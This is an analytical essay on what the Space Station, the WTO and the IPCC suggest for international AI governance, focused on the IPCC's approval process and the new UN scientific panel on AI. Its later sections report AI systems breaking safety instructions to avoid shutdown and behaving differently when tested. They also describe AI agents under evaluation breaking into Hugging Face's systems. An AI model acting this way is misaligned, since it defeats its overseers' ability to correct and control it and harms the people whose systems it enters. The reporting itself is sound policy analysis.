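# What the International Space Station, the WTO and the IPCC teach about governing AI

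## What the three organisations do and why AI is compared with them

The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees trade rules, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate science. All three are long-running ventures in which governments cooperate, sometimes with governments they distrust. Governments and researchers who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these or similar ventures as models. The three do different jobs, admit members on different terms and rely on different things to keep them in, so they offer different lessons for AI.

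### How each one works

In January 1998, fifteen governments signed the agreement that governs the Space Station: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states. It replaced a 1988 agreement that Moscow had not joined. The first module reached orbit in November 1998, and crews have lived aboard since November 2000. Each partner owns the parts it supplies. A state can join only if the existing partners agree, and China is not a partner. The partners aim to decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes only if no partner objects. When they cannot reach consensus, agreements between their space agencies let the American chair settle most operational questions. The partnership has produced a working laboratory, the experiments that crews run there, and a set of interface standards, which specify only how separately built parts connect.

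Many of the WTO's rules are older than the organisation. Governments had been cutting tariffs together since 1947 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. They signed the WTO's founding agreement at Marrakesh in April 1994, and it took effect on 1 January 1995. The WTO has grown from 128 original members to 166, which account for over 98 per cent of world trade, according to EIN Presswire's *Thirty years of WTO accessions*. New members must negotiate to join, which took Oman three to four years and Kazakhstan nearly two decades. By November 2026 Ethiopia had signed 11 of the 17 market-access deals it needs, according to *Ethiopia's WTO Bid Has 6 Trade Deals Left* (The Rio Times, 2026).

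The WTO gives its members a set of binding agreements and a procedure for settling disputes about them. Its staff in Geneva cannot punish anyone. According to the WTO, members enforce the rules themselves, and individual countries impose any trade sanctions, with the authorisation of the whole membership.

WTO members normally decide by consensus too. A footnote in the founding agreement defines consensus as existing when no member present at the meeting formally objects (Naidu, 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). Silence therefore counts as assent, and a single objection can block a decision. The agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members have almost never held one. Every member must accept any change to the consensus rule, or to the rule that plurilateral agreements (agreements among only some members) can enter the WTO's rulebook only by consensus.

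Naidu, who works at the South Centre, a policy institute that developing countries run in Geneva, classified the reform proposals that WTO members had made by mid-2026. All of the proposals affirmed consensus, but several included ways to get around it. Argentina would require a member that objects to a plurilateral agreement to cite a vital national interest in writing. Australia suggested a lighter test for procedural decisions. India and the African and least-developed members defended the current text. The founders of an AI body would face the same difficulty if they copied the consensus rule, because any member could later refuse to give up its veto.

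The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy. Its 195 members are governments that belong to the UN or the meteorological organisation, and none had to negotiate entry as WTO applicants do. The IPCC does no research of its own, according to its website. Volunteer scientists review the published literature and write assessments in three working groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. Government representatives meet at least once a year and work by consensus. They set the budget, agree on the outline of each report, elect the chair and a 34-member Bureau, and approve the finished reports, according to the IPCC's description of its structure.

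### What governing AI across borders could involve

International governance of AI could mean that governments agree on what the evidence shows, write technical standards, enforce them, build something together or share the benefits. A technical standard is a published specification of how to make or do something, and it is voluntary unless a law requires it. Much of the later discussion uses names for these jobs that come from two surveys published in 2023. The surveys predate some developments; for instance, the UN General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on AI.

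*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions for such institutions. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping states carry them out, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. Several of its writers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such rules would bind.

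Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. They placed the IPCC under scientific consensus-building and the WTO under coordination of policy and regulation. The Space Station fits best under international joint research, beside CERN (the European particle-physics laboratory) and the fusion reactor ITER, the two precedents that Ho and colleagues cite for a joint AI safety project.

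| Job | Functions in Ho and colleagues | Models in Maas and Villalobos | Which of the three does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on evidence | Build agreement on opportunities and risks | Scientific consensus-building | IPCC |
| Writing rules and standards | Set norms and standards; support their implementation | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | WTO for trade rules; the station's partners for their own interfaces |
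| Enforcing them | Monitor compliance; control inputs | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | WTO, through disputes that members bring; none of the three controls inputs |
| Building together | Support safety research; develop frontier AI | International joint research | Space Station |
| Sharing benefits | Distribute and enable access | Distribution of benefits or access | None as its main task |
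| Responding to emergencies | No separate function | Stabilisation and emergency response | None as its main task |

Ho and colleagues also judged which functions would serve which aims. For managing geopolitical risk, they answered "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, "maybe" to developing and distributing AI, and "no" to the rest, including building agreement on evidence and setting standards. If they are right, an IPCC for AI would do little by itself about a technological race, in which each side speeds up, and may cut precautions, for fear that the other will develop the technology first. These answers are untested judgements, and they probably undervalue agreement on evidence, since states that come to agree about a danger may also change how fast they are willing to develop AI.

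### Who draws the comparisons

The IPCC comparison is among the oldest. France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and after the proposal failed at the G7 in 2019, negotiations moved to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee superintelligent AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea.

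The search for a single model then lost momentum. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that people who list institutional analogies for AI have seldom examined in detail whether they fit. It expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies with none in charge. Microsoft held a workshop with specialists on aviation, nuclear, climate and financial bodies. Its *Global Governance* (2024) came to a compatible view, that people should identify which functions AI needs before choosing an institution to copy. Some proposals already combine several models. Maas and Villalobos describe one by Gutierrez that borrows from the IPCC, Interpol and the WTO's dispute system, with an arbitration board to hear complaints from states and AI developers.

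Copying an institution is only one option. Maas and Villalobos list four others. A state can rely on the effect of its own laws abroad, or states together can apply existing international law, adapt existing bodies, or create something without precedent. They add that states have recently preferred extending existing arrangements to creating new ones, a trend that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations tend to overlook.

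A recent example is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (November 2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The paper calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. It takes from the IPCC the idea of scientific assessments that experts keep updating, and from the WTO impartial and enforceable dispute settlement. It also draws lessons from the bodies for nuclear energy, health, aviation and shipping. It warns that AI governance cannot simply replicate any of these, because AI systems act autonomously, keep changing and cut across every sector. The warning is sound, but the paper does not apply it to the individual bodies. For example, it credits the WTO with efficient dispute resolution, although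 the WTO's appeal stage stopped working in December 2019.

### When an analogy carries over

Scholars have studied the comparison with nuclear technology most closely, and it shows how such reasoning goes wrong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA's inspectors track physical material, whereas AI is software. States controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private firms lead in AI. Hiroshima gave governments a shared view of the danger, and no event has done the same for AI. Even the closest parallel, between enriched uranium and advanced chips, is loose. Chips emit no radiation for a detector to find. Once someone releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, others can run it without the chips that produced it, and nuclear material has no direct equivalent.

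The lesson also depends on which episode of nuclear history a writer picks. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams Hatz reviews, say the plan failed because the Soviets suspected it would lock in American dominance. They say the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because each superpower had by then become vulnerable to the other.

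Hatz still defends the analogy. She argues that it gives analysts a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, provides warnings from schemes that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not much alike. Her defence is fair, particularly about warnings, but it does little to show whether copying a nuclear institution would work. Her sample may also lean towards works that favour the analogy, because she left out those that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or without making recommendations.

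Any two fields differ, so pointing out differences between AI and space, trade or climate settles little. An analogy with the International Space Station, the WTO or the IPCC holds only if the conditions that made that organisation work also exist for AI. Four such conditions matter for these three.

One difference between AI and these three cases is who holds the technology. Governments set tariffs, and space agencies run the station's modules, so the parties to both arrangements can carry out what they promise. The IPCC works from published research. Ho and colleagues count 234 scientists and 14,000 papers behind a recent assessment. But companies build most frontier AI, and they know far more about it than governments do. Cihon and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about new technologies, found that states struggle to agree on central rules when a few of them have clearly unequal stakes,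 or when private industry is much better informed than governments. They judged that both obstacles apply to AI.

Another condition is that others can check conduct. An exporter notices an illegal tariff on the first bill, and engineers can test whether a docking port fits. Checking how a company trained a model is much harder. Ho and colleagues describe methods ranging from self-reporting to detecting and inspecting large data centres, and observe that states find intrusive checks harder to accept. Baker, in one of the works Hatz reviews, is more hopeful, arguing that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. It is therefore unclear whether AI meets this condition, and the answer may differ between a rule about computing power and a rule about a model's behaviour.

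What a state loses by leaving varies widely among the three. A WTO member can leave on six months' notice, as Cato Institute's *World Trade Organization Myths versus Reality* explains, so the benefits of membership have to keep it in. The station's partners depend on one another because none can run the joint system without the others' parts. A government that left the IPCC could still read every report, so membership demands little, but the panel has almost no hold over anyone. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to models or computing power only to states that take part. They also raise possible import restrictions on AI from countries without certification, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that fail international aviation rules. The weakness is that the states leading in AI need shared access least, and their participation matters most.

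The last condition is how fast the subject changes. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of tariff talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a cut of 26 per cent, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to reach 38 per cent. Tariffs were still recognisable at the end of the talks. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A rule that names a particular capability or size of model is therefore likely to go out of date quickly. A rule that fixes a procedure, such as who tests a model and who sees the result, could last longer. Cihon and colleagues point to sunset clauses and scheduled renegotiation as ways to revise other rules.

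## How the IPCC produces findings that governments accept

Governments adopted the IPCC's current rules for writing reports in 1999 and last amended them in 2013. Scientists write the text, but governments set the outline beforehand and agree the summary sentence by sentence at the end. This procedure has given states that agree on little else a shared account of climate science. Since 2024 it has also allowed a small group of states to hold up the timetable without disputing any findings.

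### From outline to finished report

A report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, accredited observer organisations and members of the elected Bureau nominate these experts. For a special report on extreme events and disasters, more than 100 experts from 51 countries met in Oslo in March 2009, according to the IPCC. After the meeting, the member governments decide whether to commission the report, and agree its scope, schedule and budget.

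Governments also nominate authors, but the Bureau of each working group selects them. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), it may appoint experts whom no government nominated. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of experts with and without IPCC experience. Governments elect the Bureau, so the selection is still open to political influence. At a session in Bangkok in March 2026, Russia complained that the selection for the seventh assessment had been unfair to it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). The bulletin's writers attend the panel's closed sessions, and their reports are the fullest public record of them.

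Most of the published work that IPCC authors assess is peer-reviewed. Where more than one view has significant scientific support, they must present each view and the arguments for it.

Experts then review the authors' first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts comment on a revised draft, and governments later comment in writing on the summary. Two to four review editors for each chapter, who cannot be its authors or reviewers, check that the authors deal with the comments. Ho and colleagues' count of 234 scientists and 14,000 papers covers a single report, Working Group I's volume on physical science in the sixth assessment. That report drew 78,007 comments before it came out in August 2021: 23,462 on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 on the final draft for governments. After governments accept a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the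 authors' replies, so anyone can check whether an objection changed the text.

The co-chairs of the working group write the Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers and officials are most likely to read. Delegates then go through it line by line with the authors present, in a process the IPCC calls approval. For Working Group I in 2021, this took two weeks of online meetings. Delegates take disputed sentences into smaller groups with the authors and come back with new wording. Under the rules, they should consult the lead authors to keep the summary consistent with the main report. A government that still disagrees can have its view recorded, but delegates normally keep negotiating until nobody objects.

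The chapters go through a lighter process called acceptance. By accepting them as a whole, governments signify that they find them comprehensive, objective and balanced, and the cover must state that the report was "not approved in detail". The authors remain responsible for the content. After acceptance, they may change the substance only to keep the chapters consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the changes in writing. The wording governments negotiate for the summary can therefore lead to edits in the scientists' chapters.

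### What "likely" means

Authors must express uncertainty in fixed terms, known as calibrated language. One of its two scales, the likelihood scale, matches terms to probabilities. "Virtually certain" means at least 99 per cent, "extremely likely" at least 95, "very likely" at least 90 and "likely" at least 66. "About as likely as not" covers 33 to 66 per cent, and "unlikely" means 33 per cent or less. The ranges overlap, so a "likely" outcome may have any probability from 66 to 100 per cent.

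The other scale rates confidence in five steps from "very low" to "very high". Authors judge confidence by how much good evidence exists and how far it agrees, so a finding that many independent studies support gets high confidence. They normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high, because a precise probability based on thin evidence would mislead readers.

This separation is fairly recent. The US Environmental Protection Agency's compilation *IPCC Principles and Procedures* (2016) reprints the guidance for the fourth assessment, which defined "very high confidence" as at least a nine-in-ten chance of being correct. Readers could easily confuse that with "very likely". The IPCC dropped the numbers from the confidence scale for the fifth assessment.

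The finding on human influence shows the terms at work, because every assessment has addressed it.

| Working Group I report | Finding on the human role in warming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming broadly matches climate models, but natural variability could also explain it | None given |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None given |
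| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | At least 66% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to have been the main cause since the mid-20th century | At least 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

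The 2021 row is about whether people have warmed the planet, while the three before it are about whether people caused most of the warming. A separate sentence in the 2021 summary gives a best estimate that people had caused 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, against an observed rise of 1.06°C, so in effect all of it. In March 2023 governments approved the summary of the whole sixth assessment, whose opening sentence states that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming", as quoted in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

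Delegates fought hardest over the cautious sentence of 1995. At the approval meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to it, and the meeting replaced the draft's "appreciable" with "discernible". Ben Santer, lead author of the underlying chapter, then revised it to match the summary, as the procedure required. Opponents of climate policy accused him in the press of tampering with the science. Saudi Arabia's delegates still joined in approving later, stronger sentences, because the published evidence had grown and each summary had to agree with its chapters.

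### Why governments accept the text, and what that costs

A government whose delegates have agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily call it biased afterwards. Other institutions rely on this agreement. The International Court of Justice drew mainly on IPCC reports for its July 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations, as Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning* notes.

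Governments can approve an IPCC report without endorsing its findings or acting on them. In October 2018 they approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States said that acceptance did not imply endorsement of the specific findings. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, though they could not change its text.

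When a delegate proposes new wording, the authors can answer that the chapter does not support it, and the rule that the summary must be consistent with the full report backs them. A government can therefore seldom insert a claim that the science contradicts, but it can get a sentence softened or removed. When governments approved the summary on mitigation in Berlin in 2014, they cut graphs that sorted emissions by countries' income, although the full report kept them. At the 2023 approval session, which ran two days over, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway watered down language on cutting emissions, according to Quartz. China tried to delete the figures for the emission cuts needed to hold warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same figures in a chart.

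As a result, summaries tend to be cautious. Readers can be fairly sure that the science supports the claims in a summary, but much less sure that the summary includes everything important from the chapters.

The process is also slow. Governments agreed the outline of the 2021 physical science report in September 2017, nearly four years before publication. The whole sixth assessment took from October 2015 to March 2023, partly because of the pandemic and an unusual number of special reports. Such delays are tolerable in climate science because its main conclusions change gradually. Conclusions about AI, which the UN's new scientific panel has to assess, change faster.

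### The glacier error and the review of 2010

The IPCC's best-known mistake was in a chapter, which governments check less closely than the Summary for Policymakers. The fourth assessment's report on impacts, published in 2007, described the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The claim was not in the summary, so no delegate had to approve it. The IPCC expressed regret for it only in January 2010.

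That March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body that national science academies had set up, to review the panel's procedures. In its report that August, the council judged the assessment process a success overall. It found that reviewers had questioned the passage on the glaciers, but that the authors had not considered their comments properly. The council called for stronger review editors, clearer handling of sources without peer review, consistent use of the uncertainty terms, a policy on conflicts of interest, and an executive committee to act between sessions. It also wanted governments to send written comments on a summary before meeting to approve it.

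The panel took up most of this. Its decisions at Kampala in November 2011, published with a revised set of procedures (IPCC, 2011), covered the transparency of reviews and the conduct of approval sessions, among other things. The rules now include a round of written government comments before each approval session, an annex on the use of literature and a protocol for investigating possible errors. A committee checks for conflicts of interest every year. The reforms made mistakes easier to catch and correct, but they kept line-by-line approval and consensus, and the next trouble came from consensus.

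### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The seventh assessment began in July 2023. In each earlier cycle, governments agreed on a publication schedule for the reports within two years of starting, and in the first they needed only seven months, according to the *Q&A* on the dispute from Carbon Brief, a British climate news site. This time they have failed to agree on one at six in-person sessions in a row: Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026.

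The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' progress towards the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The next one ends in November 2028, and the working groups' co-chairs have proposed finishing all three main reports by that September. Many European, Latin American and small island states support this schedule, as do the least developed countries as a group. They argue that the stocktake would otherwise rest on science from 2021 and 2022. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that the last assessment was a "critical element" of the first stocktake because IPCC authors could rebut governments' claims in the room.

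Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus want the reports on adaptation and mitigation in 2029. They say a faster schedule would overload reviewers and weaken the science. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's official contact for the IPCC, made the most concrete argument for a slower schedule, saying that scientists in developing countries need more time to do research and publish it before the cut-off date. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake. India points out that even if the reports were ready in 2027, the next assessment could not be finished in time for the 2033 stocktake.

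Some of these reasons are sound. A cycle of about seven years cannot stay aligned with a five-year review, and a task group that worked on the mismatch until 2020 found no solution. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was "clearly" obstruction but also legitimate concern about inclusion. The case for delay is weaker when it comes from large oil producers, whose sales would suffer from stronger climate policy. The least developed countries, which have the fewest reviewers to spare, want the earlier date. Zambia suggested in Addis Ababa that the panel could meet that date if reviews did not overlap and poorer countries had more support, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

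The IPCC's approval procedure works well for settling wording, but it does not help governments agree on when a report should appear. A delegate who objects to a sentence has to answer authors who can point to the chapter behind it. No chapter can show that a report should appear in 2028, so governments can object to the timetable without evidence. Because the IPCC decides by consensus, a few governments can maintain such an objection indefinitely, much as a single member can block decisions at the WTO.

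By the Bangkok meeting, the dispute had spread to previously routine business. The timetable was not on the draft agenda, so some small delegations had stayed at home. Saudi Arabia, India and others insisted on adding the timetable, and the meeting then rejected several proposals for how to continue the discussion. Delegates could not approve the minutes of the previous three sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the countries that had spoken on each side. Saudi Arabia opposed counting speakers, and India argued that numbers do not matter where decisions need consensus, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Saudi Arabia also demanded that Working Group I delete an account of a workshop on climate tipping points from a progress report, arguing that such text would need line-by-line approval.

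Long meetings also exclude the countries on whose behalf both sides argue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (2025) describes how the Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours and many delegations from small islands and the least developed countries went home before the final decisions. When the same thing began to happen in Addis Ababa on 16 October 2026, Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session, and the least developed countries supported him. By then governments had agreed on most items, including a process for the panel's own use of AI, but not on the timetable or the budget.

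### Money and the American departure

The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and since 2024 it has spent more than it receives. In March 2026 its secretariat projected that the money would run out by the end of 2028, when the main reports are due. Skea said contributions were 3.5 million Swiss francs a year and would have to exceed 5.8 million unless the panel cut its spending sharply.

The United States had been the largest funder, giving an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden, according to Hindustan Times. In January 2026 President Trump ordered it out of the IPCC and 65 other international organisations. At recent exchange rates the lost contribution is about 1.5 million francs, well over half of the shortfall Skea described. Much of the fund pays for delegates and scientists from developing countries to attend, so the American exit makes the demand for wider participation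 harder to meet. One proposal in Addis Ababa would have paid for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

The deadlock began in January 2024, while the United States was still taking part, so the departure did not cause it. Some American scientists also remain involved. Kate Calvin was still reporting to governments as co-chair of the working group on mitigation two months after the exit. The panel does lose American money and consent. If the United States stays away, its delegates will not have agreed to the next summaries, and its government will be able to dismiss them more freely than it could in 2018. Returning would be easy, since no country has to negotiate entry.

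Governments resumed the suspended session online on 1 December 2026. Early on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 and again put off a decision on the timetable (Down To Earth, 2026). The budget is about 10 million francs, nearly three times the yearly contributions that Skea had cited. The governments that oppose the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when countries from five continents opposed them and China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. France is a party to the dispute, so this account may favour its own side. The deal left funding undecided for some meetings that the main reports need, according to a Climate Home News story summarised in UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование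 ключевых встреч*.

Drafting has continued because governments have approved the work one year at a time. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors signed an open letter after Addis Ababa promising to carry on. Yearly approval can't work for much longer. Skea told Carbon Brief that the rival timetables begin to set different dates for author meetings and reviews during 2027. Every session that ends without a decision makes the 2028 timetable harder to meet, which favours the governments that want 2029. The next session, in Singapore in March 2027, has to take up the timetable again and approve the summary of the cycle's first report, on cities, line by line.

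## Scientific panels on AI and how they differ from the IPCC

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review research on AI for governments in roughly the way the IPCC reviews climate science. A team of experts writes the report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who also co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. Like the IPCC, the report and the panel summarise existing research and leave policy recommendations to others. But governments do not negotiate their text, which lets the scientists publish within months but means that no government has agreed to what they publish.

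### How the two bodies began

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" returned in 2023, after the French and Canadian plan for a panel had moved to the OECD. Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert agreement on AI's opportunities and risks. They acknowledged that researchers had studied advanced AI far less than the climate, and that politics could distort the commission's work. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

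The next month, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety, and Britain commissioned a report on the state of the science with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in 2024. The full report followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in France, according to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the project page of Britain's science ministry, DSIT. A second edition came out in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to the report. Some 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate advisers, who have no veto over the text.

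An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended the UN panel after spending nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI (Minkara, 2026). Governments agreed to the idea in September 2024. They settled the details on 26 August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

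That unity ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. The other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote. Two Americans still sit on the panel because members serve in a personal capacity. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the United States could have stopped the panel at this point. The General Assembly can decide by vote, so the panel started work without the consent of the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

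### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | An elected Bureau, mostly from people whom governments nominate | The chair and his team; Britain chose the chair | The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call; the General Assembly appoints |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No; advisers comment | No |
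| How often it reports | About every seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs on single topics |
| Evidence | Published work, most of it peer-reviewed | Published work, including preprints and company reports | "Existing research" on non-military AI |
| Who receives the findings | Member governments and the UN climate talks | Mainly governments at the AI summits | The General Assembly and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

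To guard against domination by one country or company, the UN allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and it requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Industry employees can serve, and one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Compared with the IPCC's selection process, the UN's gives the Secretary-General more influence over membership and leaves less to bargaining among government representatives.

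The limit to non-military AI matters because the panel cannot assess fear of a rival's military advantage, which is one reason states might race to develop AI. In its July report, the panel also treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate where it touches on military matters.

The resolution does not require the panel to rely on peer-reviewed work. The preliminary report lists 386 references, including preprints, company announcements and news stories. Such a requirement would have excluded much of the latest evidence, because peer review often takes longer than a model stays at the frontier.

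The two AI bodies are also less independent of each other than their separate origins suggest. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN panel's July report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including on deception by AI systems and on the difficulty of regulating before the evidence is available. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews.

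### What the UN panel found and how sure it was

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covers subjects from farming to child safety, and three of its findings are most directly relevant to international rules.

The panel found that AI capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI systems, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. According to one study the panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Models may have memorised the answers during training, and some can detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

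It also found that very few actors build the most capable systems. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. A handful of private firms therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards and release.

The panel concluded that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

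The panel expressed uncertainty much more loosely than the IPCC does. Its July report has no scale of likelihood or confidence. The panel used ordinary words such as "may" and "reportedly", set conflicting studies side by side, and listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. On jobs, for example, it noted a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

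This approach shows disagreement openly but doesn't tell readers how likely the gravest risks are. The panel wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which a minister could take to mean one chance in a hundred or one in two. IPCC authors who lack the evidence to give a probability must still rate their confidence. The panel could adopt that half of the IPCC's system without inventing any numbers.

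Writing the report quickly also made it somewhat less accurate. According to the executive summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. The error is minor, but the IPCC's rounds of outside comment are meant to catch such errors. The panel plans to consult external experts more widely for its later reports.

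### Speed against consent

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report less than four months later. Ressa said at a United Nations briefing that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. If the rate of progress the panel reported continued, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double about seven to twelve times in the nearly four years that the IPCC spent on its 2021 physical science report. If governments negotiated an AI summary at the IPCC's pace, it would describe systems that few people still used by the time they approved it.

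Line-by-line approval could also stop an AI report from appearing. The consensus rule has let a few governments hold up the timetable of the IPCC's current assessment since 2024, and the commercial and security interests in AI are at least as strong as those in oil.

When a reporter compared the panel with the IPCC at the July briefing, Bengio defended the decision to keep governments away from the text. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, citing the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries. He added that people who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. The IPCC's record only partly supports him, since governments have softened its summaries but seldom falsified them.

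Reports written without governments can still be cautious, because scientists who seek consensus among themselves also tend towards caution. Ressa described the July text as the minimum that all 40 members could accept, and said the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. Leaving governments out mainly saves time and removes their veto.

The drawback is that governments can dismiss the result. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government, and no panel member has to endorse every point. A government that dislikes a finding can truthfully reply that it never agreed to it. IPCC approval is not legally binding either, but it makes that reply much harder.

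As a middle course, governments could accept the report as a whole, as they do with IPCC chapters, which would take days rather than weeks. But the resolution does not provide for this, and acceptance by consensus looks out of reach because the United States opposes the panel itself. The General Assembly could accept a report by majority vote, but the governments whose agreement matters most would be in the minority.

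The panel issues frequent updates to keep pace with AI, and an early test of this approach went fairly well. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's July report had described AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown, but only in laboratories. On 21 September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on the break-in. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explained that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

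The panel updated its assessment in only about two months, but to do so it released the brief as an "advance unedited version". The International AI Safety Report similarly published two short updates between its first and second editions. Such updates keep the evidence current, but they don't secure governments' consent, because no government has endorsed them.

### Evidence that companies hold

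Climate scientists can consult temperature records, satellite data and ice cores without relying on oil companies, but much of the equivalent evidence about AI is held by the firms that build it. In its July report, the panel noted that these firms largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model's release, and nobody outside verifies them. Bengio pointed out at the briefing that companies use unreleased models to write code for the next generation, so outsiders cannot directly study the systems that might matter most.

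The resolution asks the panel to review "existing research" and gives it no power to test models or demand data. An assessment that relied on confidential data would lack one of the IPCC's strengths, because readers could not look up all the evidence.

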